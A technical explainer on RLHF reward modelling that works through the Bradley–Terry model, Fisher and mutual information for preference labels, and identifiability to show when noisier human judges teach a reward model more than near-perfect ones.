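# Why noisier human judges can teach a reward model more than near-perfect ones

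## Preference labels, reward models and noisy judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals, such as helpfulness, that people can easily recognise but can't write down as a formula. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of that model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a numerical score that agrees with the comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

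Reward models are trained on preference labels. A judge (also called an annotator, rater, labeller or teacher) reads a prompt and two outputs, and the label records which output the judge thinks is better. Developers ask for comparisons because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write the good one themselves. The preferred output can still be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the judge prefers it, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that the common practice is to discard the strength and keep only the direction. A reward model therefore has to learn how much better one output is than another mostly from labels that record only which one the judge preferred.

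Human preference labels have become expensive, so it matters which judges provide them. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on human comparisons and estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or some $36 at the US minimum wage. Lambert estimates that a single human label for language models in 2026 costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

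### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a whole text into one number. In training it scores both outputs of a labelled pair. Write r₁ for the score of the output the judge chose and r₂ for the score of the other. The training procedure then lowers the quantity

−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

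The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, so σ(r₁ − r₂) is the model's predicted chance that the judge would choose as he did. Training on the label shifts the two scores to favor the judge's choice, by a lot if that predicted chance was low and hardly at all if it was already near 1.

When labels on similar pairs conflict, they push the scores in opposite directions. The pushes balance when the predicted probability that an output is preferred equals the share of labels favouring it. If 73% of the labels favour one output, the scores settle about one unit apart. If 88% do, they settle about two units apart. A reward model learns from this balance how far apart scores should be. Only the differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

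Developers use a trained reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N outputs for one prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes outputs for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process repeats over many rounds.

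The training rule rests on an assumption about judges that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and that analysts have used to rank sports teams from match results. Let Δ be the reward gap, the difference in true value between the two outputs. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(the judge picks the better output) = σ(βΔ) = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

The rationality parameter β sets how sharply a judge's choices respond to the gap. At β = 0 the judge tosses a coin, and at very large β he almost never errs. (The symbol is not safe across papers. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) a larger β means a noisier judge.)

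| βΔ | Chance of picking the better output | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38 in 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 27 in 100 |
| 2 | 88% | 12 in 100 |
| 4 | 98% | 2 in 100 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3 in 10,000 |

When the gap doubles from 4 to 8, the probability rises by less than two percentage points. This flattening is called saturation. The table also shows why an error rate alone does not describe a judge. The formula depends only on the product βΔ, so the same judge with β = 1 errs on 27% of pairs whose gap is 1 and on 2% of pairs whose gap is 4.

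There are different ways to explain why choices would follow this curve. In one derivation, the judge perceives each output's value plus a random disturbance and picks the output with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models its annotators this way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula by assuming that each judge is perfectly consistent but has his own leanings, and that the randomness comes from which judge receives the pair. When each pair gets only one label, an inconsistent judge and a group of consistent judges who disagree with each other produce the same data.

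Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) observe in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that almost all deployed systems treat their labels as if they all came from one judge with a fixed noise level. Yet in the projects the paper cites, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

### Gap-dependent errors, random flips and bias

"Noise" covers several different failings, and the case for noisy judges depends on keeping them apart.

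Gap-dependent noise, the kind the Bradley–Terry model assumes, causes frequent errors when two responses are close in quality and rare errors when they are far apart. For example, a judge with this kind of noise sometimes prefers the slightly worse of two good summaries but never prefers gibberish to a good summary. How often the judge errs on a pair therefore gives some information about the size of the quality gap.

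Random flips are errors, such as slips of the hand, that occur at a fixed rate whatever the gap between the two outputs. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that trains on simulated judges of both sorts, notes that flips corrupt easy and hard comparisons alike, and so add labels "that no reward function can explain". Flips can also mislead a learner about the size of the gaps. An otherwise perfect judge who hits the wrong key 10% of the time picks the better output in 90% of comparisons, whether the gap is trivial or enormous. A learner that models him as a Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1 will estimate every gap at about 2.2, because σ(2.2) is about 90%.

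Consistent bias is a preference for the wrong thing. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a teacher whose scoring rule is the true rule plus a fixed tilt in some other direction, with no randomness in its answers. This teacher always gives the same answer to the same question, and the answer is wrong whenever the tilt reverses the order of two outputs. Human judges have tilts too, towards length, familiar formatting and flattery. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from AI systems have low noise and high bias. Consistency is poor evidence of accuracy, because a judge who always picks the longer answer would pass any test of self-agreement.

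*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses simulated teachers, each with one flaw. One follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, one is perfect except that it flips its answer 10% of the time, and one gives too much weight to the end of the clip. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses this design but applies all three flaws at once, along with skipped queries and ties.

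### When order is enough and when size matters

Ordinal information says which output is better. Cardinal information says by how much.

Some uses of a reward model require only the correct order of outputs, which a judge who never errs supplies. Best-of-N sampling, for example, keeps the top output, which is the same whether the scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300. Sun and colleagues argue on this basis that Bradley–Terry isn't indispensable, since any reward function that preserves the true order is enough for choosing among sampled outputs.

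Preference labels become a problem when a developer has to trade off one prompt against another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 on the paper's scale, while Model B is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. B wins on more prompts, but A's total improvement is far larger. The paper's impossibility proof uses the same idea with two prompts. Two developers agree on which output is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any training method will give them both the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them.

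Comparing risky options also requires knowing how much better one output is than another. Suppose one model always writes a fair output, while a second writes a good one half the time and a bad one the other half. If bad, fair and good outputs are worth 0, 1 and 3, the second model averages 1.5 and beats the first. If they are worth 0, 2 and 3, their order is the same, but the second model loses because it still averages 1.5 and the first now averages 2.

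In RLHF, a language model samples its outputs at random, and reinforcement learning raises their average reward. Whitfill and Slocum show that maximising average reward across prompts is mathematically the same problem as maximising expected utility over lotteries in decision theory. The rewards must therefore be correct up to one common scale factor and a constant for each prompt, which requires far more information than an ordering of the outputs. Learning such rewards is difficult even when the labels are accurate. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes that every label correctly records the preference between two outputs, as a perfect judge's labels would.

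### What a judge's mistakes reveal

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use an example of two teachers to argue that a less exact judge can teach more. Output A is worth slightly more than output B. The perfectly rational teacher picks A every time, so the learner can infer that A is better but not by how much. The other teacher sometimes mixes up outputs of similar value. He usually picks A but occasionally picks B, so the learner can also infer that the gap is small.

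Some numbers make the asymmetry plain. Let the second teacher have β = 1 and let him compare the pair 100 times. If the gap is 0.5, he will choose A about 62 times. If it is 4, about 98 times. The perfect teacher chooses A 100 times in both cases. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula round gives the gap from the share p of choices that went to A:

Δ = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

With p = 0.62 and β = 1 this comes to about 0.5.

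Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice frequencies measure the right thing. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with it, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health advice to dangerous advice, but the stakes are far higher in the second case. This objection seems right, and it limits what the two-teacher example can show. Choice frequencies reflect how easily people see a difference, so they are a good guide to value only where small differences in value are also hard to see. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually hold a single label per pair, from which nobody can compute a frequency. This second objection is weaker because, as Sun and colleagues explain, a reward model pools evidence from many pairs with similar features. Errors on one pair can therefore inform the estimate for another, provided the model has picked up the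 features that matter.

Noisier judges can teach a reward model more only under certain conditions, and in practice wrong labels often just do damage. Lee and colleagues found that two leading learning methods did fairly well with simulated teachers whose labels were correct, but often did poorly with teachers who made Bradley–Terry errors or flipped labels at random. In the same experiments, on a hard task with a four-legged walker, a teacher who marked near-equal pairs as equal was more useful than one who always named the winner. Knowing that a gap is small therefore seems to help, but it is harder to infer this from a teacher's errors.

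A reward model can learn how much better one response is than another from noisy labels only if the judges' error rate depends on the size of that gap. Random flips and bias carry no information about size, and a model that treats them as gap-dependent errors will infer sizes that the data don't support.

Whether a noisier judge teaches more also depends on what the learner already knows. Barnett and colleagues assume that each judge's β is known and constant. Without that assumption, a 62% preference for one output could mean a reward gap of 0.5 from a judge with β = 1 or a gap of 5 from a much noisier judge with β = 0.1. The sharper judge is also more informative when the learner has no idea which output is better, and his answer becomes predictable only once the learner is fairly certain of the order.

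The choice of pairs can completely remove the noisy judge's advantage. Where βΔ is 8, he errs only three times in 10,000, so a few hundred of his labels will probably look just like a perfect judge's. A developer who uses scores only to pick the best of sixteen drafts also doesn't need to know how much better one draft is than another, while every label that ranks the worse draft first still makes the best one harder to identify.

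## How much one label says about the size of a difference

Fisher information measures how precisely data can fix an unknown number near its true value. Applied to preference labels, it turns the example of the two teachers into a formula for how noisy the most useful judge should be. The best judge for measuring a gap of a given size picks the better output about 92% of the time, so it is less noisy than the example suggests. Before a learner has determined which output is better, it usually benefits from an even more accurate judge.

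### Fisher information in a single label

Suppose a judge's β is known and we want to estimate the gap Δ between outputs A and B from the judge's picks. The judge picks A with probability q = σ(βΔ). A change in Δ is detectable only if it moves q enough to stand out from the random scatter of the picks. The Fisher information in one pick is the square of the rate at which q changes with Δ, divided by the variance of the pick. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives the general form of this rule for planning experiments with yes-or-no outcomes.

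On the logistic curve, q moves with the gap at the rate βq(1 − q), and a yes-or-no outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q). So

I = [βq(1 − q)]² / [q(1 − q)] = β²q(1 − q).

If each label carries information I about the gap, no unbiased estimate from n labels can have a variance below 1/(nI). For example, if I is 0.25, the standard error with 400 labels is at least 0.1.

Because of the factor β², a label from a sharper judge carries more information about the gap when the choice frequency is the same. Suppose two judges both pick A 60% of the time, one with β = 1 and one with β = 2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap is about 0.41 for the first judge and 0.20 for the second. If the learner misjudges the frequency by one percentage point, its estimate of the gap is off by about 0.04 for the first judge and 0.02 for the second. The error is half as large for the same number of labels,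 so each label from the β = 2 judge carries four times as much information.

Because of saturation, a label carries less information about the gap as the judge's choices become more consistent. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the judge splits evenly, about 0.02 when he picks A 98% of the time, and zero when he never errs. With β = 1, a rise in q from 50% to 51% corresponds to an extra 0.04 of gap, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to an extra 0.70. Near certainty, a small error in the estimated frequency therefore produces a large error in the estimated gap. The same problem appears in Sun and colleagues' proof that Bradley–Terry reward models converge on the true rewards. Their bound on the error in a gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so it grows without limit as the preference approaches certainty, and they advise comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward. *Reviving The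 Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's strength.

Xing (2026) warns in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* against using q(1 − q) alone to judge how informative a label is. A judge who tosses a coin splits his labels evenly, which maximizes q(1 − q), but the labels carry no information. On a pair with a gap of 1, a judge with β = 0.1 picks the better output 52% of the time, so q(1 − q) is almost at its maximum, but each of his labels carries only 0.0025 of information. A label from a judge with β = 2 carries 0.42 on the same pair.

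### The best judge for a given gap errs 8% of the time

With the gap Δ fixed at 1, the information per label first rises as the judge becomes less noisy, from 0.20 at β = 1 to 0.42 at β = 2, and peaks at 0.44 near β = 2.4. It then falls to 0.28 at β = 4 and 0.02 at β = 8, because q(1 − q) shrinks roughly like e^(−βΔ), which outweighs the growth of β².

To find the peak for any gap, write x = βΔ, so that I = x²q(1 − q)/Δ². Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

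x(2q − 1) = 2,

which holds at x ≈ 2.40. The best sharpness for a gap Δ is therefore about 2.40/Δ, and a judge with that sharpness picks the better output 91.7% of the time. The most that one label can carry is about 0.44/Δ².

Measuring a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 228 labels from the ideal judge, 509 from a β = 1 judge and about 4,700 from a β = 8 judge. The last figure is rough because the β = 8 judge would err only once or twice in 4,700 comparisons, and one error more or less would change the estimate a lot. The figure of 228 applies to any gap measured with a standard error of a tenth of its size, provided the judge's sharpness matches the gap.

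Transport researchers found the same peak in the 1990s. They ask travellers to choose between hypothetical trips, such as a slow cheap one and a fast expensive one, to learn what a saved minute is worth. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues worked out which pairs of trips would most precisely estimate the weight that travellers give to time or cost. This unknown weight multiplies a known difference in minutes or pence. The mathematics is the same for the judge, where a known β multiplies an unknown gap. They found that the best pairs have a scaled difference in utility of 2.399, so that 91.7% of choices go one way and 8.3% the other, probabilities they call the "magic P's".

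This went against common practice. Most designers included near-ties because they thought marginal choices were the most informative, although Gunn had argued against 50/50 choices as early as 1981. Clark and Toner (1997), in *Application of Advanced Stated Preference Design Methodology*, calculated how much the new rule would improve a survey of nine choices. A conventional design, with choice probabilities from 50/50 to 92/8, gave a t-ratio (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.32 for the weight on cost. A design with every choice close to 92/8 gave 1.96. The highest possible t-ratio for nine choices is 1.99, the square root of 9 × 0.44, so even nine ideal comparisons leave a standard error about half the size of the estimate.

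Hearing tests follow the same pattern. As a tone gets louder, a listener's rate of correct answers rises along an S-shaped curve. Shen and Richards (2012) show in *A maximum-likelihood procedure for estimating psychometric functions* that trials at the midpoint of the curve carry no information about its steepness. The best trials for estimating steepness lie towards the two ends.

The designers who liked near-ties were partly right. For one judge with a fixed β, β²q(1 − q) is largest when the gap is zero, so his labels give the smallest absolute error on pairs that are nearly equal. But choosing judges requires knowing how sharp a judge should be for a given pair, which is what the 92% rule provides.

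The rule suggests that a developer with ordinary annotators has little reason to look for noisier ones, except for pairs with wide gaps. Freedman and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% to 37%. If two judges are equally accurate and err independently, these rates imply that each picks the better output in about 87% to 76% of cases. Both figures are below 92%, so on a typical pair from such projects, a more accurate judge would have taught the learner more about both the size of the gap and the order. This is a rough inference, because accuracy varies from pair to pair and some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste.

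The 92% figure also depends on the shape of the curve. If judges' perceptual errors are normally distributed, which gives a probit model, the same calculation gives a best accuracy of about 94%. The two curves are so similar that one could rarely distinguish them from data, and the difference has no practical importance.

### Close pairs call for sharper judges

The best β is 2.40/Δ, which depends on the gap Δ, so no judge is best for every pair. The table gives the Fisher information of one label for judges of different sharpness and pairs with different gaps.

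| β | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 0.66 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |

At a gap of 0.1, the order of the judges reverses. The β = 2.4 judge, who was ideal at a gap of 1, now picks the better output only 56% of the time and yields 1.4 units of information per label. The β = 10 judge, who was almost useless at a gap of 1, yields 19.7. The ideal judge for this pair would have β = 24 and would still make a mistake in 8% of comparisons.

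Real people differ enough for this reversal to matter. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in each pair, which was at most 3 steps. The participants' fitted β ran from 0.45 for the noisiest to 2.70 for the sharpest. For pairs one step apart, the formula gives a label from the sharpest participant nine times as much information as one from the noisiest (0.43 against 0.05). For pairs three steps apart, the noisiest participant's label carries fifteen times as much as the sharpest's (0.033 against 0.002).

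The second comparison assumes that the sharpest participant errs three times in 10,000 on the widest pairs and never presses the wrong key. That is hard to believe of anyone over more than a thousand trials, and such slips ruin the evidence that a sharp judge's errors could provide. If a judge records the opposite of what he meant 2% of the time, and the learner knows this rate, then at a gap of 1 the judge's information falls by a tenth for β = 1 (from 0.20 to 0.18), by more than half for β = 4 (from 0.28 to 0.13), and by 98% for β = 8 (from 0.02 to 0.0003). The last drop is so large because the β = 8 judge's slips outnumber his genuine misjudgements by about sixty to one, and the learner can't tell the two apart.

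Random slips also lower the accuracy at which a judge is most informative. When 2% of answers are flipped, the most informative judge is one whose recorded answers are right about 88% of the time. Shen and Richards find a similar shift among listeners whose attention lapses. The estimates get worse, and the best trials become ones that listeners answer correctly less often. Slips therefore make both noisy and sharp judges worse teachers, but they strengthen the case for choosing the noisier one.

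A reward model learns weights on features that pairs share, so a label on one pair also gives evidence about others. Shen and colleagues derive the Fisher information for the last layer of such a model. Each pair contributes p(1 − p) multiplied by the products of its feature differences, so a good set of comparisons has varied features and moderate reward gaps. Their formula has no β² because they treat all the labels as coming from one judge, whose sharpness is included in the scale of the scores. They tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, on two datasets and three language models. Two rules from the classical theory of experimental design, applied to this last layer, gave the best and most stable results. This is good evidence that the formula is useful for picking pairs, but the experiments did not vary the judges.

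The simplest reward model has one feature with one unknown weight. If the true weight is 1, a label on a pair with gap Δ provides (βΔ)²q(1 − q) of information about that weight, which again peaks at 0.44 when βΔ is 2.40. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 0.1 and half have a gap of 1. A judge with β = 2.4 provides an average of 0.23 per label, nearly all of it from the wide-gap pairs. A judge with β = 24 provides 0.22, nearly all of it from the narrow-gap pairs. A judge with β = 8 provides 0.08, because he is too sharp for the wide-gap pairs and not sharp enough for the narrow-gap ones. The best judge therefore depends on the spread of gaps in the data, and a moderately sharp judge can be less informative than either a noisier or a sharper one.

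### While the order is still open

Fisher information is a local measure. It describes how well labels distinguish a gap of 1 from a gap of 1.01, assuming the learner's estimate is already close. Atkinson and Woods call experiments planned this way "locally optimal", since the best plan depends on the values the experimenter wants to find. A wrong guess can lose most of the attainable information. Choosing a β = 2.4 judge on the guess that the gap is 1 yields 3% of that information if the gap is really 0.1, and 9% if it is really 3. The formula also requires β to be known.

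A more serious limitation is that this measure gives a value of zero to a perfect judge's label on a pair with a gap of 1, even though that label rules out every negative gap. Mutual information, the average drop in the learner's uncertainty about the gap when it sees the label, does reflect that information. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the amount that settles a question with two equally likely answers.

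Suppose the gap is either +1 or −1, with equal chances. Before the learner knows the gap, the label is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip, so it has 1 bit of entropy. If the learner knew the gap, it could predict a perfect judge's label with certainty, so that label gives 1 full bit of information about the gap. A judge with β = 2 would still pick the worse option 12% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits of entropy even when the gap is known. His label therefore gives only 0.47 bits of information about the gap.

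Suppose A is certainly better and the gap is either 0.5 or 2. The perfect judge picks A in both cases, so his label carries 0 bits about the gap. A β = 1 judge picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so his label carries about 0.07 bits.

| β | Bits if Δ is −1 or +1 | Bits if Δ is 0.5 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
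| 4 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.01 |
| Perfect judge | 1 | 0 |

A label gives steadily more information about the order as the judge gets sharper. Information about the size of the difference peaks near β = 2, where each label gives only about a ninth of a bit for telling a gap of 0.5 from a gap of 2. A learner can estimate size from noisy labels, but it needs many of them.

Xing gives a formula for the evidence about order. If the gap is either +δ or −δ, each label provides on average

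βδ · tanh(βδ/2)

units of evidence for the true order over the false one, and this keeps growing as β does. To hold the risk of getting the order wrong to 5% when δ is 1, a learner needs at least 4 labels from a β = 1 judge and at least 325 from a β = 0.1 judge. The same expression turns up in the peak for size. Since 2q − 1 equals tanh(βΔ/2), the condition x(2q − 1) = 2 picks out the sharpness at which the evidence about order reaches exactly 2 units per label. Any further sharpening adds evidence about the order and removes information about the size.

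A learner that has no idea which output is better can't learn anything about the size of the difference from a single label, however noisy the judge. A wide gap makes the judge more consistent, but the learner doesn't know in which direction, so it expects "A" with 50% probability whatever the size. The tilted-bars experiment supports this. Xing finds that one choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed gap and 0.0001 bits about its size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, since participants took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the widest gaps. He concludes that the size is missing from the labels and that annotation platforms should release response times.

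Recording response times seems sensible, but a label can carry more information about size than the figure of 0.0001, which comes from a design in which either bar was equally likely to be the better one. If the learner already knew which bar was better, and gaps of 1, 2 and 3 steps were equally common, one choice at the participants' pooled β of 1.14 would give about 0.05 bits of information about the size of the gap. Repeated labels also help, even before the learner knows the order, because a judge repeats an answer more often when the gap is larger. If a judge with β = 1 is asked twice and the errors are independent, the two answers match in 53% of cases when the gap is 0.5 and in 79% when it is 2.

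The best judge depends on what the learner already believes. For beliefs that follow a bell curve, Barnett and colleagues calculate which β would leave the learner with the smallest expected error after one more label. They measure error both by squared distance from the truth and, separately, by log loss. Minimising expected log loss is the same as maximising mutual information. When the belief is centred on zero, a larger β is better, because the learner mainly needs to find out the sign. Broad beliefs also favour a larger β, since a sharp judge's answer rules out many possibilities. When the belief is narrow and lies to one side of zero, the best β in their calculations is about 1.

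They also warn against a popular shortcut in active learning, choosing the query that removes the largest volume of possible rewards. A less noisy judge always removes more volume, so this shortcut would always select the least noisy judge, even when that judge's answer would do little to make the belief about the reward more accurate.

When the learner's belief about the gap has a small variance, the mutual information of a label is roughly half the Fisher information times that variance (in units of 1.44 bits), so the same judge maximises both measures. Shen and colleagues similarly note that, for a bell-shaped belief, shrinking the variance is equivalent to reducing the entropy. The two measures diverge when the belief is wide enough to include both positive and negative gaps.

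Suppose the size of the gap is 0.5 or 2 with equal chances, and the learner can ask either a perfect judge or a β = 2 judge. The noisier judge becomes the better choice once the learner is about 98% sure of the order. At 95%, the perfect judge's label still carries more information, 0.29 bits against 0.19. At 99%, the noisier judge's label carries more, 0.13 bits against 0.08. Scoring by squared error puts the threshold in almost the same place, though other gaps would move it. The threshold is high here because an unexpected answer from a perfect judge would prove the learner wrong about the order. If a perfect judge is available, the learner reaches the threshold after one label, because that label settles the order and asking the same judge again would only produce the same answer.

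## What unlimited labels can and cannot reveal

Asking a perfect judge about the same pair twice adds no information, but repeated answers from a noisy judge keep improving the estimate of the reward gap between the two options. This difference determines what a learner can know from unlimited labels. A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if no other reward would produce the same data. When the pairs are fixed, a noisy judge of the right kind makes the reward identifiable, and a perfect judge often doesn't. But a perfect judge is at least as informative as a noisy one for every purpose if the learner can choose its questions freely.

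### What each judge leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much of a reward a learner can recover from each of several kinds of data. In its setting, an agent moves through an environment and earns a reward at each step. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of steps, and a fragment is any finite stretch of one, including an empty stretch. The return is the sum of the rewards, with each step's reward discounted by one more factor of γ than the last. The judge compares two fragments or two trajectories, and the reward gap Δ is the difference between their returns. The paper uses "Boltzmann noise" to mean the Bradley–Terry formula applied to Δ.

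Suppose a judge has Boltzmann noise with a known β, and the learner asks him to compare a single step with a fragment of no steps, whose return is zero. If he prefers the single step with frequency p, the inverted Bradley–Terry formula gives its reward as (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p)). With β = 1, a step he prefers to nothing 73% of the time is worth 1, and a step he prefers to nothing 27% of the time is worth −1. Repeating this comparison gives the reward of every possible step, including the reward function's zero point. The rewards of impossible steps remain unknown, but they matter only if a developer later uses the reward function in a different environment.

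If the judge sees only whole trajectories from a starting state, even unlimited labels leave slightly more of the reward undetermined. Suppose the agent gets a bonus whenever it enters a certain state and loses it when it leaves. The bonuses cancel along the way, so if all starting states carry the same bonus, every trajectory's return shifts by the same constant. No comparison can detect this change, which is called potential shaping. It does little harm because it never changes which behaviour is optimal, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

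A judge who never errs gives the learner only a ranking. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the learner can never recover the overall scale. How much else it can recover depends on the environment. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the lower-reward action twice also earns 1 + γ, so the judge rates it equal to taking the better action once. Only rewards in that ratio produce the tie, so a perfect judge reveals everything but the scale in this example.

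In other environments the learner gets only the order of the rewards and the position of zero. The paper's example has a single non-zero reward, so any order-preserving change only rescales it. A clearer example has two outputs, each of which ends the episode. If both have positive value and the first is better, the ranking is the same whether they are worth 2 and 1 or 200 and 1. RLHF on a single prompt is similar because the reward model scores each output once, and the judge never compares one excellent answer with the sum of two fair ones.

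| What the judge compares | Judge | What unlimited labels leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Boltzmann noise, β known | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories | Boltzmann noise, β known | Potential shaping; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Fragments | Never errs | At best the scale; at worst everything but order and zero; rewards of impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories | Never errs | At least the scale, potential shaping and rewards of unreachable steps |

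With unlimited labels, the learner can work out a perfect judge's answers from a noisy judge's by checking which option wins more than half the time, but it can't do the reverse. Both judges therefore reveal the full order of the options in this limit, and the noisy judge's only advantage is that he also reveals how much better one option is than another.

For many purposes, the lost information doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they study are sufficient to compute the best behaviour in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when actions have random outcomes, because choosing between risky actions requires cardinal information, meaning how much better one outcome is than another.

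The theorems assume unlimited repeats of every pair and apply to every finite β. Under that assumption, the size of the gap can be recovered from a judge who errs once in 485 million comparisons (βΔ = 20) but not from one who never errs, although no developer could tell the two apart. The theorems prove that gap-dependent errors contain information about size, but they give no reason to prefer a judge with β = 1 to one with β = 3. Only a calculation for a limited number of labels could give one, and Skalse and colleagues leave such calculations to future work.

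### The judge's noise supplies the unit

The recovery formula divides by β, so a learner that doesn't know β gets only the product βΔ, even from unlimited labels. It can still measure gaps, but only in a unit that depends on how unreliable the judge is. One unit is the gap at which he picks the better output 73% of the time. A perfect judge provides no such unit, because he picks the better output every time, however small the gap. Psychometricians have the same problem when they try to measure ability from error-free test answers. The unit is useful only if it stays the same, and it changes if the judge is more careful on some pairs than on others.

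Not knowing the unit matters little for ranking models, because doubling every reward doesn't change which model has the highest average. The unit does matter when a developer weighs reward against something else. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts far from its starting point. If the learned rewards are twice as large, the same penalty restrains the model half as much, though developers can fix this by tuning the penalty. Merging scores from two judges with different unknown β is harder, because the sharper judge will seem to care more about everything.

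Getting the form of the noise wrong is worse. Suppose a judge with β = 1 also hits the wrong key 2% of the time, and the learner doesn't allow for it. With unlimited labels, the learner will settle on these values:

| True gap | Gap the learner infers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 3.88 |

The estimates of the narrow gaps are nearly right, but the estimate of the widest is off by half, and more labels won't correct it. This example shows why Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on "the precise structure of the decision noise".

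The learner can work out the relative sizes of the gaps without knowing the exact logistic curve, as long as it knows that the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap and rises with it. If he prefers A to B as often as he prefers B to C, the two gaps must be equal, so B lies halfway between A and C. With enough outputs of closely spaced value, the learner can build a whole scale out of equal steps. The 2% slips wouldn't affect this method, because equal gaps would still produce equal frequencies. The method fails if accuracy depends on something other than the gap, such as how easy a mistake is to spot.

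### Why random flips never help

Although a judge's errors can reveal size, a developer can never teach a learner more by corrupting some of a perfect judge's labels, because the learner could corrupt them itself.

The general argument goes back to *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), which treats one experiment as more informative than another if, whatever the user is trying to do, any risk achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives the simple half of the proof. Suppose that judge 2's labels are judge 1's labels with a random 10% flipped. A learner with judge 1's labels can flip a random 10% of them itself and then do whatever it would have done with judge 2's, so it can always do at least as well with judge 1. This kind of random alteration is called garbling. Blackwell's theorem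 also establishes the converse, which is harder to prove, that if one judge is at least as useful as a second for every purpose, the second judge's labels must be a garbling of the first's.

Gap-dependent noise is different because it enters before the choice. A Bradley–Terry judge perceives the gap as Δ + Z, where Z is a random error (the difference between the two Gumbel disturbances), and picks A if the total is positive. To imitate a β = 1 judge by flipping a perfect judge's labels, the learner would have to flip 27% of them when the gap is 1 and 12% when it is 2. The learner can't do this because it doesn't know the gap. Blackwell's theorem then implies that the noisy judge is better for some task, such as telling a gap of 0.5 from a gap of 2. The perfect judge is still better for learning the order from a single label.

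The same reasoning applies to two imperfect judges, such as one with β = 1 and one with β = 2. If the gap is either +1 or −1, the β = 1 judge's labels look exactly like the β = 2 judge's with 20% flipped at random, so the sharper judge is better for every purpose. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possibilities, the comparison depends only on the two error rates. If the gap is either +2 or −2, the sharper judge is again better, but the flip rate is 10%. The noisier judge can have an advantage only when the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap could be any of these four values, no single flip rate works, and the noisier judge becomes more useful for some purposes.

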